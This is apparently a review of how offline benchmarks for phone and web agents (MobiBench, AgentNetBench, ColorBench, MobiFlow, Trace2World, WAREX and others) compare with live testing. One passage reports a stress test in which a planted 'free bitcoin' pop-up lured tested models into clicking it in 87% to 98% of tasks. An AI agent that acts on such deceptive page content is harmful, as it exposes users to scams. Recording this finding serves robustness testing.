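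Accepting only one action as correct would have hidden much of the difference between models. GPT-4.1 led the smaller GPT-4.1 mini by 10.0 points with several accepted actions (42.72% to 32.68%), but by only 4.3 points with one (27.36% to 23.03%). The comparison also helped locate faults. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its proposed actions, it corrected 80 wrong ones but made 127 correct ones wrong. Im and colleagues did not check whether these differences between configurations also appear in live tests.

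Im and colleagues' results for four smaller models show a risk of strict scoring, because two kinds of step largely determined both the scores and the ranking. These models, each with about 7 billion parameters, completed between 0% and 7.7% of tasks. When Im and colleagues ignored the steps for opening an app and declaring the task finished, the range rose to between 29% and 39%, and GUI-Owl moved from last place to second. They suspect that the models had seen too few examples of these two actions in training, because each occurs only once per task.

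### AgentNetBench

Wang and colleagues built AgentNetBench from 100 tasks recorded on Windows and macOS, and added by hand alternative correct actions at each step. The benchmark compares typed text by how many characters differ, and requires the agent to declare the task finished at exactly the right step. It reports step accuracy, whereas the MobiBench validation compared task success.

They compared these scores with live results on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, which runs on a third operating system, Ubuntu. They expected the two to agree best when agents are allowed few steps and so have little time to recover from mistakes. They report a "clear positive correlation" between step accuracy and live success within 15 steps, and say it follows a power law, with live success proportional to step accuracy raised to a fixed power. They give no correlation coefficient in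 the text, but their tables include both scores for five models.

| Model | Correct steps on AgentNetBench | Live success, 15 steps | Live success, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| OpenAI CUA | 73.1% | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% | 26.6% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% | 34.8% |

For these five models, the rank correlation is 0.9 at either step limit, and a straight line accounts for 92% of the variation in live success within 15 steps. This is encouraging, especially since the recordings and the live tests used different operating systems, but an unrelated score would rank five models this well by chance about 4% of the time. Much of the fit comes from the gap between the general-purpose Qwen models and the three models trained to use computers. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored only six points below OpenAI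 CUA on the recordings but completed about a sixth as many live tasks within 15 steps.

The ranking's one error is the order of OpenAI CUA and OpenCUA-7B. At 15 steps their live scores are so close that the difference could be noise, but at 100 steps OpenAI CUA leads by almost five points. Wang and colleagues trained their OpenCUA models on other sessions from the collection that supplied the test, and they acknowledge that this raised those models' offline scores. OpenAI CUA was also much better at recognising when a task was finished (80.0% against 44.3%), but that step occurs only once per task, so it has little effect on an average over all steps.

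*VideoAgentTrek* (2025) trained a model on videos of people using computers and reported gains over its baseline models on both the recorded AgentNetBench and the live OSWorld-Verified. This modestly supports using recordings to check whether a new training method has helped.

The relation between step accuracy and live success is less useful for predicting success rates. A power law fitted to the five models reaches 100% live success at a step accuracy of about 85%, so it cannot hold for much better agents. None of the five completed more than 35% of the live tasks, whereas the best agents that Aggarwal and colleagues tested in 2026 scored above 90% on the OSWorld tasks the researchers selected.

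## The case for graph-structured datasets as stand-ins

MobiBench and AgentNetBench accept several actions at each step but still fix the next screen in advance. In a graph-structured dataset, the agent's action determines which recorded screen comes next, so the agent can make a mistake and undo it. Song and colleagues, who built ColorBench from Chinese phone apps in October 2025, make the fullest case for testing agents this way. They worry that better scores on fixed recordings may not correlate with better performance on a real phone. They argue that a graph can keep the stability of recordings while giving the agent much of the freedom it has on a real phone.

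### How an agent moves through the graph

Song and colleagues define the graph as *G* = (*V*, *E*), where *V* is the set of nodes (screen states) and *E* is the set of edges (*Nᵢ*, *Nⱼ*, *a*). The action *a* takes the agent from *Nᵢ* to *Nⱼ*. For a click, *a* specifies a box on the screen, and any click inside the box counts. For typing, it specifies the text to type. The graph is strongly connected, so an agent can get from any node to any other.

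A node can hold several screenshots. The front page of a shopping app, for example, may show new recommendations each time, but its search box always works the same way. ColorBench keeps such versions in one node and shows the agent one at random. Two nearly identical screenshots belong to different nodes if an action separates them. Tapping "follow" on a profile may change only the label on one button, but separate nodes are needed to record whether the agent tapped it.

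One ColorBench task is to order dry-fried beef for delivery from a hotpot restaurant on Meituan, without cutlery. An invented run with one wrong turn shows how the graph works:

1. The agent starts at the phone's home screen, as in every task, and opens Meituan. The program shows it the app's front page.
2. The agent clicks a point near the top of the screen. The program finds an edge whose box contains that point, here the search bar, and shows the search page.
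3. The agent types the restaurant's name and opens the restaurant's page.
4. It clicks a set meal for people eating in. The graph includes this mistake, so the agent sees the set-meal page.
5. The agent notices the error and goes back to the restaurant's page.
6. It opens the delivery menu and carries on with the order.

MobiBench would have failed the whole task at step 4. On the graph, the mistake costs the agent two actions.

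Song and colleagues do not say what ColorBench does when an action matches no edge, such as a click outside every labelled box. If the agent stays on the same screen, it can try again, but if the run ends, it fails the task. Two testers who handle such actions differently could therefore get different scores from the same graph.

Later benchmarks, including *MobiFlow* with the artificial responses described earlier, state their rules. *SMAN-Bench* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), another phone benchmark, accepts only a fixed list of search queries. *ElderBench* reduces near misses by accepting clicks up to 50 pixels away and text that roughly matches. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), which replaces a simulated physical environment with a graph, avoids most of the problem by giving the agent a list of actions to choose from, but this makes the test easier in one respect because the agent no longer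 has to think of the action itself.

On a real phone, the "back" button usually returns to the previous screen. If two routes lead to the same node, a single "back" edge can be right for only one of them, unless the program records the agent's route. More generally, merging two screens into one node assumes that nothing the agent did earlier affects what happens next. That is reasonable for an empty search page, but a checkout page needs a separate node for each relevant combination of items in the basket.

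### From app maps to test environments

Graphs of app screens predate today's agents. Zhang and colleagues cite work from 2015 on "window transition graphs" for Android. According to Song and colleagues, agents have mainly used such graphs to learn their way around an app while carrying out a task.

The largest collection of this kind is Mobile3M, from *MobileVLM* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2024). To build it, a program explored 49 popular Chinese apps on an emulator, trying the controls on each page and visiting nearby pages before deeper ones. It collected 3,098,786 screenshots and 20,138,332 actions. The main difficulty was duplication. If each page offers 50 actions, four steps produce 50⁴, or 6.25 million, pages, many of them copies. The program therefore compared each new page with the five most similar ones it already had, and treated two pages as the same if fewer than five elements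 and less than 30% of the pixels differed. Wu and colleagues used the graph to teach their model which action leads from one page to another, not as an environment for testing agents.

*Mobile-Bench-v2* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of SMAN-Bench, turned Mobile3M into a test by choosing paths through the graph and then having AI models write instructions that those paths would fulfil. This produced more than 12,000 tasks, 800 of which were sampled for testing. An agent could either follow a fixed path or search the graph freely for up to 25 steps, succeeding if it reached the final page. The scoring also gave credit for key steps, such as choosing the right memory, chip and colour when buying a laptop.

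Xu and colleagues tested the same models both ways, which shows what changes when an agent's mistakes affect its later steps. They used two programs that turn a general model into a phone agent, AppAgent-v1 and Mobile-Agent-v2. The table gives success rates on the simpler tasks for the five models they tested in all four conditions.

| Model | AppAgent-v1, fixed path | AppAgent-v1, graph | Mobile-Agent-v2, fixed path | Mobile-Agent-v2, graph |
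|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-40B | 1.0% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 21.1% | 20.6% | 13.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 20.5% | 12.6% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4v | 6.0% | 3.0% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 18.5% | 19.8% | 13.5% | 25.6% |

With Mobile-Agent-v2, all five models did better on the graph than on the fixed path, but with AppAgent-v1, three of the five did worse. GPT-4o did better with AppAgent-v1 on the fixed path, but with Mobile-Agent-v2 on the graph. Xu and colleagues explain that the fixed path always gives the agent a correct history, whereas on the graph an agent can get trapped by its earlier errors. Mobile-Agent-v2 handles this better because it checks whether each action had the expected result.

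This is good evidence that a graph measures something a single path misses. It doesn't show which score is closer to performance on a phone, because the agents did not attempt the same tasks live. The two modes also gave agents different information. Only the graph mode showed them the page they had expected alongside the current one, to help them reflect.

A fixed path also cannot reveal whether an agent gets into loops. On SMAN-Bench's more complex tasks, Xu and colleagues found that Qwen2-72B repeated a sequence of actions 3.4 times per run on average, compared with 0.09 times for GPT-4o.

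ColorBench changed the approach in three main ways. First, it recorded a new graph for testing instead of reusing one collected for training, and deliberately included agents' mistakes. Second, it used longer tasks, most of which involve more than one app. Third, it separated screens by what an action changes. Mobile3M's rule compares appearance, so it would probably merge a profile page before and after the agent taps "follow". Merging the two pages hardly matters for training a model to navigate, but a test that merges them cannot detect whether the agent has followed the person.

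### How Song and colleagues built ColorBench

Song and colleagues combined automatic exploration with recordings by people:

1. They explored four apps breadth-first: WeChat (messaging), Meituan (delivery), JD (shopping) and Xiaohongshu (social media). One AI model identified the controls on each page near the front of the app, and another tried them. This yielded 6,300 screenshots.
2. Trained operators carried out long tasks on real phones by several routes and took a screenshot at each step. A model inferred the action between each pair of screenshots, and the researchers checked its answers. This added 1,343 screenshots.
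3. They had AI models attempt the same tasks, noted where the models clicked wrongly, and recorded the branches that followed.
4. To merge duplicates, a model wrote a description of each screenshot. When two descriptions were similar enough, a model looked at both images and judged whether an action separated them.
5. People corrected the merged graph, removed near-identical images and added 50 screenshots to fill gaps.

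Each click also needed a box. Two models proposed one generous and one tight box, a third model chose between them or drew a new one, and human experts corrected the result.

The finished graph has 1,989 screenshots, about a quarter of those collected. It supports 175 tasks in 21 apps, with 74 tasks that stay within one app and 101 that use more than one. The best route averages just over 13 steps, not counting advertisements and pop-ups. Each task has at least two correct routes and several typical wrong ones.

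The graph's detail is uneven because the systematic exploration covered only four of the 21 apps. For the other 17, the graph presumably contains little beyond what the operators and models did during particular tasks, so an agent that takes an unusual path through one of those apps is more likely to reach a screen that was never recorded.

Song and colleagues used GUI-Owl-32B to label the boxes and then tested it along with other models. This could also have raised its score slightly, if its labels reflected where it tends to click and the experts didn't correct them.

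### Milestones and scores

ColorBench divides each task into subtasks and marks the node that shows each one is complete. Song and colleagues call these nodes milestones. An agent succeeds if it reaches every milestone, whatever route it takes. Its completion rate is the share of milestones it reaches. Suppose a task has one milestone for finding a restaurant on Meituan and another for navigating there with a map app. An agent that finds the restaurant but never opens the map app has a completion rate of 50% and fails the task.

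Success rates ranged from 4.0% (7 of 175 tasks) for two small UI-TARS models to 32.6% (57 tasks) for a version of GUI-Owl-32B that the researchers had trained further on Chinese apps. The best model without such training, Qwen3-VL-235B, completed 30.9%, and GPT-4o completed 15.4%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their low scores are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. Every model did worse on tasks that spanned several apps, which fits the idea that long tasks require planning and memory as well as accurate clicking.

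Milestones also help developers find the specific abilities a model lacks. Song and colleagues sort the subtasks into 15 abilities, such as searching, sharing and filtering. A model's score for an ability is the number of milestones of that type it reached, divided by the number of such subtasks it attempted. Subtasks it never got to because it failed an earlier one are not counted. GLM-4.5V, for example, succeeded at 73% of its searches but never managed to save anything.

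However, these scores aren't suitable for comparing models, because each model attempts a different set of subtasks. OS-Atlas-Pro-7B scored 100% on navigation and Qwen3-VL-235B scored 0%, although the first completed only 6.9% of tasks overall and the second 30.9%. Each model probably attempted only a handful of navigation subtasks, since the percentages are so round. A weak agent may also reach a subtask only when the task is easy, which raises its score. Song and colleagues warn that high scores do not directly reflect ability and that low scores are more informative, but a low score can also come from one or two attempts.

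Milestones don't measure what an agent does between them. Zhang and colleagues object that an agent that goes straight to the goal gets the same result as one that loops on the way. In tests on real phones, they compared pairs of successful runs in which different models did the same task and completed the same share of the required steps. In 23% of these pairs, the models' rates of straying from a valid path differed by at least 20 percentage points. Leaving out detours is not a flaw for someone who cares only whether an agent finishes, and most live tests work the same way. It matters more if a detour could have side effects, such as liking a post by accident.

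### What the graph adds

Song and colleagues say their approach accepts many routes, lets agents backtrack, gives stable results, avoids real-world harm and shows which subtasks cause failure. *AmbiBench* (2026) likewise presents graphs as a way to avoid the rigid paths of earlier recorded datasets.

Song and colleagues gave two models extra modules for planning, reflection and memory. Reflection alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's success rate from 17.1% to 25.1%, a gain of 14 tasks, and all three modules together raised it to 29.1%. GUI-Owl-32B gained only five tasks from reflection. A fixed recording could not have measured most of these gains, because it never shows the agent the result of a mistake, so the agent cannot notice the mistake and backtrack.

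Graph-structured datasets avoid accidents and also let agents attempt actions that some live tests exclude. Paying is one of ColorBench's 15 abilities, and an agent can attempt it on the graph without spending money. The live tests in AndroidDaily and GraceBench both stop short of payments. A graph may therefore cover some of the actions that matter most to users and that testers are least willing to allow on a real account.

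The graph fixes which screens exist and how they connect, and a fixed random seed controls which screenshot appears, but the agent may still behave differently on each run. *MobiFlow* reports that general-purpose models took varied routes through its graphs and that their results fluctuated substantially, even with the models' random sampling turned down to zero. Comparing two agents on a graph therefore still requires repeated runs.

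Graph-structured datasets are also stable because they leave out some of what changes in live apps. Zhang and colleagues argue that both ColorBench and *MobiFlow* overlook how content and controls change in real apps. ColorBench reproduces some of this variety by keeping several screenshots per node, but a graph cannot show a new change, such as a redesigned checkout page, until someone records it.

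### How large the graph needs to be

A real phone has far too many possible screens to record, so a graph can stand in for the phone only if agents visit a small fraction of them. Song and colleagues tried to show this by counting the different actions taken at each node across all their models. They left out going back, going home and opening an app, which an agent can do anywhere. The average was 1.9, with a maximum of 17 on an app's front page and a minimum of 0 where a task ends. They conclude that the screens and routes models encounter in "real-world evaluations" are limited enough for a graph to cover.

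The experiment does not support that conclusion, because the models ran inside ColorBench and could not reach unrecorded screens. The count therefore omits whatever they would have done there. The paper also doesn't specify whether the count includes clicks that matched no edge. If it leaves them out, the average mainly reflects how many edges the graph has. The average is more useful if those clicks are included, since it then shows that models of that period tended to try the same few things on a given screen.

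A graph can be large even when it averages few actions per step. With 1.9 actions at each step, there are about 4,200 possible sequences of 13 actions. The graph stays manageable because many of these sequences pass through the same screens. A more direct test would be to run agents on real phones and count how often they take an action or reach a screen that the graph lacks. Zhang and colleagues have the tools for this test, because their method of matching live runs to graphs has a label for screens outside the graph.

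*MobiFlow* offers better evidence that the number of useful actions is small. It examined 30 popular apps and found an average of 55.8 separate interactive elements per screen, of which only 1.7 were relevant to a given task. Following every element for five steps would produce about 540 million sequences, compared with about 14 if only the relevant ones were followed. *MobiFlow* therefore builds a separate graph for each task by merging several successful recordings. According to the paper, seven recordings covered every valid route for posting a comment on Weibo, a social network, and the whole process took less than ten minutes.

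*MobiFlow* criticises ColorBench for trying to map all of an app's states, which it says makes the graph explode in size. This seems unfair, since ColorBench exhaustively explored only the shallow pages of four apps and ended up with fewer than 2,000 screenshots. More importantly, MobiFlow saves space largely by leaving out wrong turns, except in a special set of exploration tasks. It argues that a commercial agent should succeed more than 95% of the time and should not wander. But agents wandered or looped in half of GraceBench's successful runs. When an agent clicks the wrong button in MobiFlow, it may stay where it is and try again, while on a phone it would first have to find its way back.

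These choices may have a large effect on scores. In MobiFlow's basic tasks, UI-TARS-1.5 succeeded 60.4% of the time and GUI-Owl 55.7%. On ColorBench, versions of about the same size succeeded 4.0% and 20.6% of the time, which reversed their order. ColorBench's tasks are often longer and cross between apps, and the two teams may have run the models differently, so the treatment of wrong turns is only one possible cause. A good result on one graph does not guarantee a good result on another, and at least one of these two graphs must rank the models wrongly for any particular set of live tasks.

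### Ten failures on a phone and on the graph

For the phone tests mentioned earlier, Song and colleagues adapted some ColorBench tasks where information in the apps had changed. They published ten tasks that failed in both settings, with the cause of each failure.

| Task | Failure on the phone | Failure on the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Find a restaurant near a landmark, then order a set meal | Clicked an advertisement while searching Meituan | Failed to search for the food on Meituan |
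| Send a friend a blogger's follower and like counts | Sent incorrect figures | Did not open the blogger's page |
| Ask an app's AI a question and save the answer as an image | Could not find the question feature | Failed to save the image |
| Compare a meal's price in three apps | Stopped after the first app | Failed to search after the first app |
| Send a friend all of a restaurant's set meals for two | Shared nothing and kept clicking to claim the deal | Shared only one meal |
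| Order a dish for delivery | Opened an eat-in meal | Did not find the delivery option |
| Find a restaurant and navigate there with a map app | Did not use the map app | Did not switch to the map app |
| Check a phone's colours in an official JD store | Did not enter the store | Did not search in the store |
| Forward the JD store's details page | Could not find the page | Could not find the page |
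| Share the JD store's homepage | Could not find the share button | Could not find the share button |

The causes match closely in six of the ten tasks: the price comparison and the last five. In these tasks the agent mostly lacked some knowledge or forgot part of the instruction, and neither problem depends much on whether the screen is live. An agent that doesn't know where JD's share button is will fail to find it in a recording too. A developer could have discovered these weaknesses from the graph alone. But the evidence is weaker than six separate matches would be, because three of them involve the same kind of store in the same app.

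In the other four tasks, a developer testing on the graph would have found a different problem than on the phone. For the AI question, the agent apparently got further on the graph, where it failed only when saving the answer, than on the phone, where it never found the feature. It also got further on the graph when sharing set meals. With the blogger's statistics, it seems to have got further on the phone, where it at least sent a message. The fourth task is the advertisement discussed earlier.

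Song and colleagues conclude that ColorBench covers the main causes of failure on real devices. They list ten examples, which can show that a graph reproduces some kinds of failure but not how common those kinds are. They call the list partial and do not explain how they chose it.

The bigger limitation is that the comparison includes no successful runs. Suppose the researchers had tested 40 tasks, of which these ten failed in both settings. If the other 30 succeeded in both, the graph would have predicted every result correctly. But if 15 succeeded only on the phone and 15 only on the graph, it would have been wrong about three-quarters of the tasks. The ten shared failures would be the same in both cases. In the second case the success rates would also be identical, at 37.5%, so matching totals would be no more conclusive here than they were for MobiBench.

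Shared failures are also easy to find when agents fail often. An agent that fails 70% of tasks in each setting would fail 49% in both even if the results were unrelated. The models tested on ColorBench failed at least two-thirds of its tasks, so a list of ten shared failures is not surprising.

*MobiFlow* gives no success rate on the phone and no correlation between the two settings. It also doesn't compare several agents on the phone, which would be needed to check whether the graph ranks them correctly. It reports that its scores agree with human assessments better than AndroidWorld's do. That agreement is useful if it means the scoring recognises completed tasks, but an agent could complete a task on a graph, as any human judge would agree, and still fail when the real app behaves differently.

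Some of the match may also result from how the graph was built. Song and colleagues point out that some of the graph's wrong turns come from mistakes a model made, which they say creates a customised test environment for that model. They regard this as support for the graph's validity, and for that model it probably is. They do not name the models whose mistakes they used or the agent they tested on the phone. If that agent was one of those models, the graph was more likely to reproduce its failures than those of a new agent, whose mistakes nobody has yet recorded.

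## The case for running copies of apps and websites

A graph of recorded screens becomes unmanageable when an app has to keep track of what the agent has done. Suppose a delivery menu has ten dishes and a customer can order up to three of each. The cart can be in 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, states, and the graph needs a separate node for every state an agent might reach. A running copy needs only the dishes and their prices, the current quantity of each, and a few rules, such as that tapping the plus button adds one. It can show the right total for two coffees and a cake even if nobody recorded that order.

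Wang and colleagues, who built Trace2World, make a similar argument against graphs. They point out that a graph records which screen followed which, but not the condition that explains why. If one recording shows a home screen for Xi'an and another shows one for Beijing, the app may have two pages, or one page with a city setting. A copy that treats the city as a setting can apply everything learned in one city to the other. On this view, recordings are most useful as evidence of how an app works, which developers can use to rebuild it.

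### How Trace2World rebuilds an app

Trace2World, published in October 2026, started from 1,570 recordings of people completing tasks in 50 Chinese apps, with 20 or 50 recordings per app. It builds each copy in five steps:

1. A language model compares all the recordings of an app and describes its structure (pages and controls), its state (values that change, such as the quantity of a dish) and its data (lasting facts, such as the dish's name).
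2. The model writes a rule for each action. The rule gives the page, the control and any condition that must hold, then what changes and which page comes next. Each rule must cite the recorded steps that support it. If two recordings conflict and nothing visible explains why, the copy leaves that behaviour out.
3. The system turns the description into a version of the app that runs in a web browser.
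4. It repeats every recorded session in the copy. A checker that has not seen the description compares the results with the original recording.
5. A coding agent fixes any differences, for up to three rounds. It can change the code but not the description.

About 75% of the recorded sessions passed on the first attempt, and the rest passed within three rounds. Wang and colleagues estimate that building a copy took 3.6 hours per app. Of the 1,884 repair edits, 233 broke a session that had previously worked, so the system reran the affected sessions from the beginning after each edit.

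### Six checks of fidelity

Wang and colleagues took 200 recorded sessions from ten apps and had a separate AI model compare each one with its replay in the copy. A session counted as a success only if it passed all six checks. They also built their own versions of two rival methods: GUI-GENESIS, which builds a separate site for each recorded task, and PhoneWorld, which builds one app from its most common types of screen.

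| Check | What must match the recording | Trace2World | GUI-GENESIS method | PhoneWorld method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach (structure) | The session can get to its end point | 98.0% | 94.8% | 57.0% |
| Surface (structure) | The right pages and controls appear | 93.7% | 83.9% | 39.3% |
| State | Changeable values start and persist correctly | 93.3% | 76.6% | 46.8% |
| Effect (state) | Each action changes the right things | 93.8% | 77.0% | 41.5% |
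| Terminal (state) | The final outcome is correct | 93.7% | 79.4% | 39.8% |
| Data | Items and their details are correct | 94.1% | 78.4% | 38.5% |
| All six | | 91.1% | 59.8% | 22.4% |

Reaching the end point is a weak test, as the GUI-GENESIS copies show. Almost 95% of their sessions reached it, but only 60% behaved correctly throughout. Human reviewers agreed with the AI model's overall verdict 90% of the time, and their verdicts ranked the methods in the same order.

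However, the 200 sessions were among those used to build the copies. The 91.1% therefore measures how well Trace2World reproduces recorded behaviour, whereas a new agent will also do things that were not recorded. Wang and colleagues give some evidence on such behaviour from 611 attempts that reached an end point by an unrecorded route. They judged 486 of these routes (80%) equivalent to recorded behaviour, including 84 for which they had to add missing parts to the copy. The other 125 were ambiguous, invalid or unresolved.

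### The same tasks in a copy and on a phone

Wang and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, before and after training it in the copies. They ran both versions on the same 100 tasks in the copies and on real phones, with the same step limits. This gives the task-by-task comparison that the published tests of MobiBench and ColorBench lack.

| Agent | Success in the copies | Success on phones | Tasks with the same result |
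|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.3% | 42.3% | 81.3% |
| After training | 65.0% | 58.7% | 85.0% |

The copies overstated success rates by only four to six percentage points. They also predicted individual results much better than chance, which would give agreement on about 53% of tasks at the trained agent's success rates. The trained agent failed on the phone in about one in six of the tasks it had completed in the copies.

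A second experiment shows how much the quality of the copy matters. Wang and colleagues built another set of copies the same way, but checked them with tests derived from the app descriptions instead of the original recordings. An error in a description could therefore carry over into its tests. Only 79.1% of sessions in these copies passed all six checks.

They then trained the same model in each set. Training in the copies checked against their own descriptions raised its success by 17.7 points in those copies, but by only 9.7 on phones. Training in the copies checked against recordings raised it by 16.7 points in those copies and 15.7 on phones. A developer looking only at scores inside the copies would have preferred the worse set, where the model apparently learned some behaviour that real apps do not accept.

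This is good evidence that an accurate copy can show whether training has helped an agent. It is weaker evidence about new apps and risky actions, because the phone tests used apps from the training set and excluded anything irreversible. They also compared versions of a single model, so they don't show whether copies rank unrelated agents correctly.

Wang and colleagues' other results suggest caution about using copies to rank agents. On their own benchmark of 1,044 tasks in the copies, their trained agent beat UI-Venus-2-9B, a similar-sized model from another team, by 61.1% to 56.8%. On AndroidWorld, UI-Venus-2-9B led by 80.2% to 63.2%. The reversal may have several causes, since the tests use different apps and the UI-Venus-2-9B score on AndroidWorld is a previously published figure. One probable cause is that an agent trained in a set of copies has an advantage when tested in them.

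### Recovering a programmer's workspace

A similar method can rebuild the conditions in which people use coding agents. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) started with 20,000 records of real coding-agent sessions from June and July 2026 and produced 129 test tasks. The records include the commands the agent ran and their results, but not a complete copy of the user's files.

AI agents restore the files that appear in the record, remove whatever the session created, and fill gaps by inference or from public sources. They also work out which software was installed at the start. The system then replays the original commands in order. For each command, a model compares the new result with the recorded one and gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means they are identical. The replay score is the average over all the scored commands:

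ReplayScore = (1/*N*) Σ*mₜ*

Here *mₜ* is the score for command *t* and *N* is the number of commands scored. Low scores point to missing files or software, which the agents add before replaying the session again.

Shi and colleagues report a mean replay score of 0.9175, and human reviewers accepted 82.6% of the recovered workspaces. The mean score can overstate the share of workspaces that behave correctly, because one missing file can ruin a task while barely changing the score. Similarly, sessions in the GUI-GENESIS copies passed an average of 82% of the individual checks, but only 60% of sessions passed all six.

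Replay also tests only what the original agent did. If that agent never opened a configuration file, the file could be missing or invented without affecting the score. A new agent that opens it would then face a different task from the one the user set. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some packages still lack core files after human checks. They tested agents in the recovered workspaces but not in the users' original ones, so the effect on agents' scores is unknown.

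### Hidden randomness in AppWorld

A run can fail to reproduce even in its original environment, though these methods treat replay as a test of whether a copy is correct. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, studied this in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps. They reran the code from all 71 failed runs in an archive of 147, using the original settings as far as they could reconstruct them. A run counted as reproduced if its printed output, database changes and benchmark verdict all matched the original.

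Only 42 of the 71 runs (59%) reproduced, but 68 did when Liu and Lu reset the random-number generator before every step. The main cause of the failures was logging in, which produces a token, text that proves who the user is. AppWorld partly randomises each token's expiry time, so a different random number gives a different token. Under the original settings, all 41 runs with at most one login reproduced, compared with only one of the 30 runs with more logins.

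Most of these differences had no effect on the outcome. When Liu and Lu ignored the printed text and compared only the database changes and the verdict, 66 runs reproduced without the resets and 70 with them. The verdict alone matched in 70 runs either way, and the remaining run was too slow to finish. This is reassuring for rescoring old runs, but less so for testing a live agent, which reads the printed text and might act differently because of it.

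Matching results can also hide differences that matter later. In one case, two replays matched on all three checks and had the same database contents, but one had used a single token for every login and the other had used 20 different tokens. Liu and Lu added code that logged out and then tried to use the first token again. The first replay rejected it, and the second accepted it and created a playlist. A replay test of a copy could miss this kind of fault, because the recorded session never reaches the action that would reveal it.

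The study looked at an old version of AppWorld and at runs by a 2024 model, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere. Liu and Lu found no mismatches in a smaller check of 12 tasks from another benchmark.

### The gap to live websites

Hsu, Yam and colleagues (2026) released *WebDS*, a benchmark of 870 data-analysis tasks on 29 websites, in two forms, one on the live sites and one with packaged copies of some of them. Comparing agents' scores on the two forms could have directly measured the difference between copies and live sites, but the paper reports scores only for the live sites, where the best agent completed 22.2% of tasks.

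Hsu and colleagues report that AgentOccam, a web agent, completed 45.7% of tasks on WebArena, which uses copies of websites, but only 4.8% on the live version of WebDS. Harder tasks are a more likely explanation for this drop than the switch from copies to live sites, because another agent, BrowserUse, also fell between two tests on live sites, from about 81% on WebVoyager to 13% on WebDS.

Copies usually leave out the faults of the real internet. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) added such faults to three existing benchmarks by placing a program between the agent and the website. Without changing the site itself, the program can delay a page, replace it with an error message or hold back the code that makes its buttons work. The table shows success rates for agents based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with and without an instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error.

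| Condition | WebArena (copies) | REAL (copies) | WebVoyager (live sites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2% |
| Network error, told to refresh | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Server error, told to refresh | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41% |

Network errors cut success by at least 70% on all three benchmarks. But the experiment introduced the faults deliberately and real ones may be rare, so copies may overstate live success by less than that. If a network error affected one WebArena task in twenty, the overall success rate would fall only from 12.4% to about 12.0%. On WebVoyager, adding one instruction restored almost all of the lost success. To predict live performance from these results, testers would need to know how often each fault occurs and how well current agents handle it.

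Kara and colleagues also added a pop-up offering free bitcoin to the REAL sites. The three models they tested clicked on it in 87% to 98% of tasks. Testing on copies without the pop-up would not have revealed this weakness.

Copies of single sites also leave out the connections between sites. Someone who forgets a shop's password may need to open an email to reset it. *From the Wild Web to the Zoo* (2026) introduces Zoo, a simulator that links email, identity management, shopping, collaboration tools and web analytics in one network. Testers can inspect the data behind every site and restore the whole network to the same starting point. They can therefore use Zoo to test security problems that spread from one service to another, though linking the sites does not by itself make each one behave like its live equivalent.

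### Finding what a copy leaves out

The main objection to copies is that they omit whatever their builders did not record or imagine, which can make a task easier or harder. During each task, Trace2World accepts actions only on controls related to that task, and notifies the agent when it rejects a tap. As in MobiFlow, this makes the task easier because the agent doesn't have to find its way back from a wrong screen. But the copy could also make the task harder by blocking a valid route that nobody recorded.

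Defenders of copies can reply that builders can find and repair omissions. Kara and colleagues added missing faults without changing the benchmarks' sites, and Wang and colleagues could extend their copies with new recordings. For ten apps, increasing the recordings from 100 to 290 raised the number of supported routes from 270 to 512, while the share of sessions that passed all six checks fell only from 92.6% to 91.1%.

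The copies still appear to have been far from complete, because the first 100 recordings supplied 2.7 routes each and the next 190 still added about 1.3 each. Live apps also keep changing, and Wang and colleagues report the cost of building the copies but not of updating them.

Replaying the original recordings cannot reveal behaviour that none of them captured. To find it, builders need new sessions on the real app. The most useful sessions are probably those where an agent gets a different result on the phone than in the copy. This happened with the trained agent on 15% of Wang and colleagues' paired tasks. They suggest changing live content and unrecorded combinations of actions as possible reasons, but did not establish the cause.

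## Whether offline scores run too low or too high

Offline scores can be lower or higher than live ones, depending on the recording, the scoring rule and the agent. In two early studies of web agents, offline scores from the same recordings were too low for some agents and too high for another. Testers therefore cannot assume that an offline score is a minimum or a maximum for the live score.

### What lowers a score and what raises it

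Offline scores run too low partly because recordings leave out valid routes. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of finding top-rated adventure films on Rotten Tomatoes, a review site. Some people filter by genre, then sort by popularity, while others sort first or reach the right page through a search engine. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) points out that Mind2Web's saved pages confine an agent to the annotated route. When Im and colleagues accepted only one action per step in phone tasks, the offline score was 16 points below the live score from their human judges. Offline scores also underrate agents that can correct their mistakes, because one wrong action usually fails the task.

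Other features of recordings make the test easier than real use. The scoring program returns the agent to the recorded path after every mistake, so errors cannot compound. This raises step accuracy and any task score that allows errors. It has little effect on a score that fails the task at the first wrong action, because until then the agent has made no mistakes to correct. Recordings also contain few pop-ups or slow pages, and the person who made them has already found whatever the task requires, such as the page with the right price.

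Pan and colleagues found that 96 of 780 Mind2Web tasks (12%) no longer worked on the live websites about a year after the dataset's release. An agent could still pass these tasks offline.

Yang and colleagues identify two faults in offline scores. Crediting only one action per screen can only lower a score. Using screens from someone else's session can raise or lower it, since the agent's own route may be easier or harder than the recorded one.

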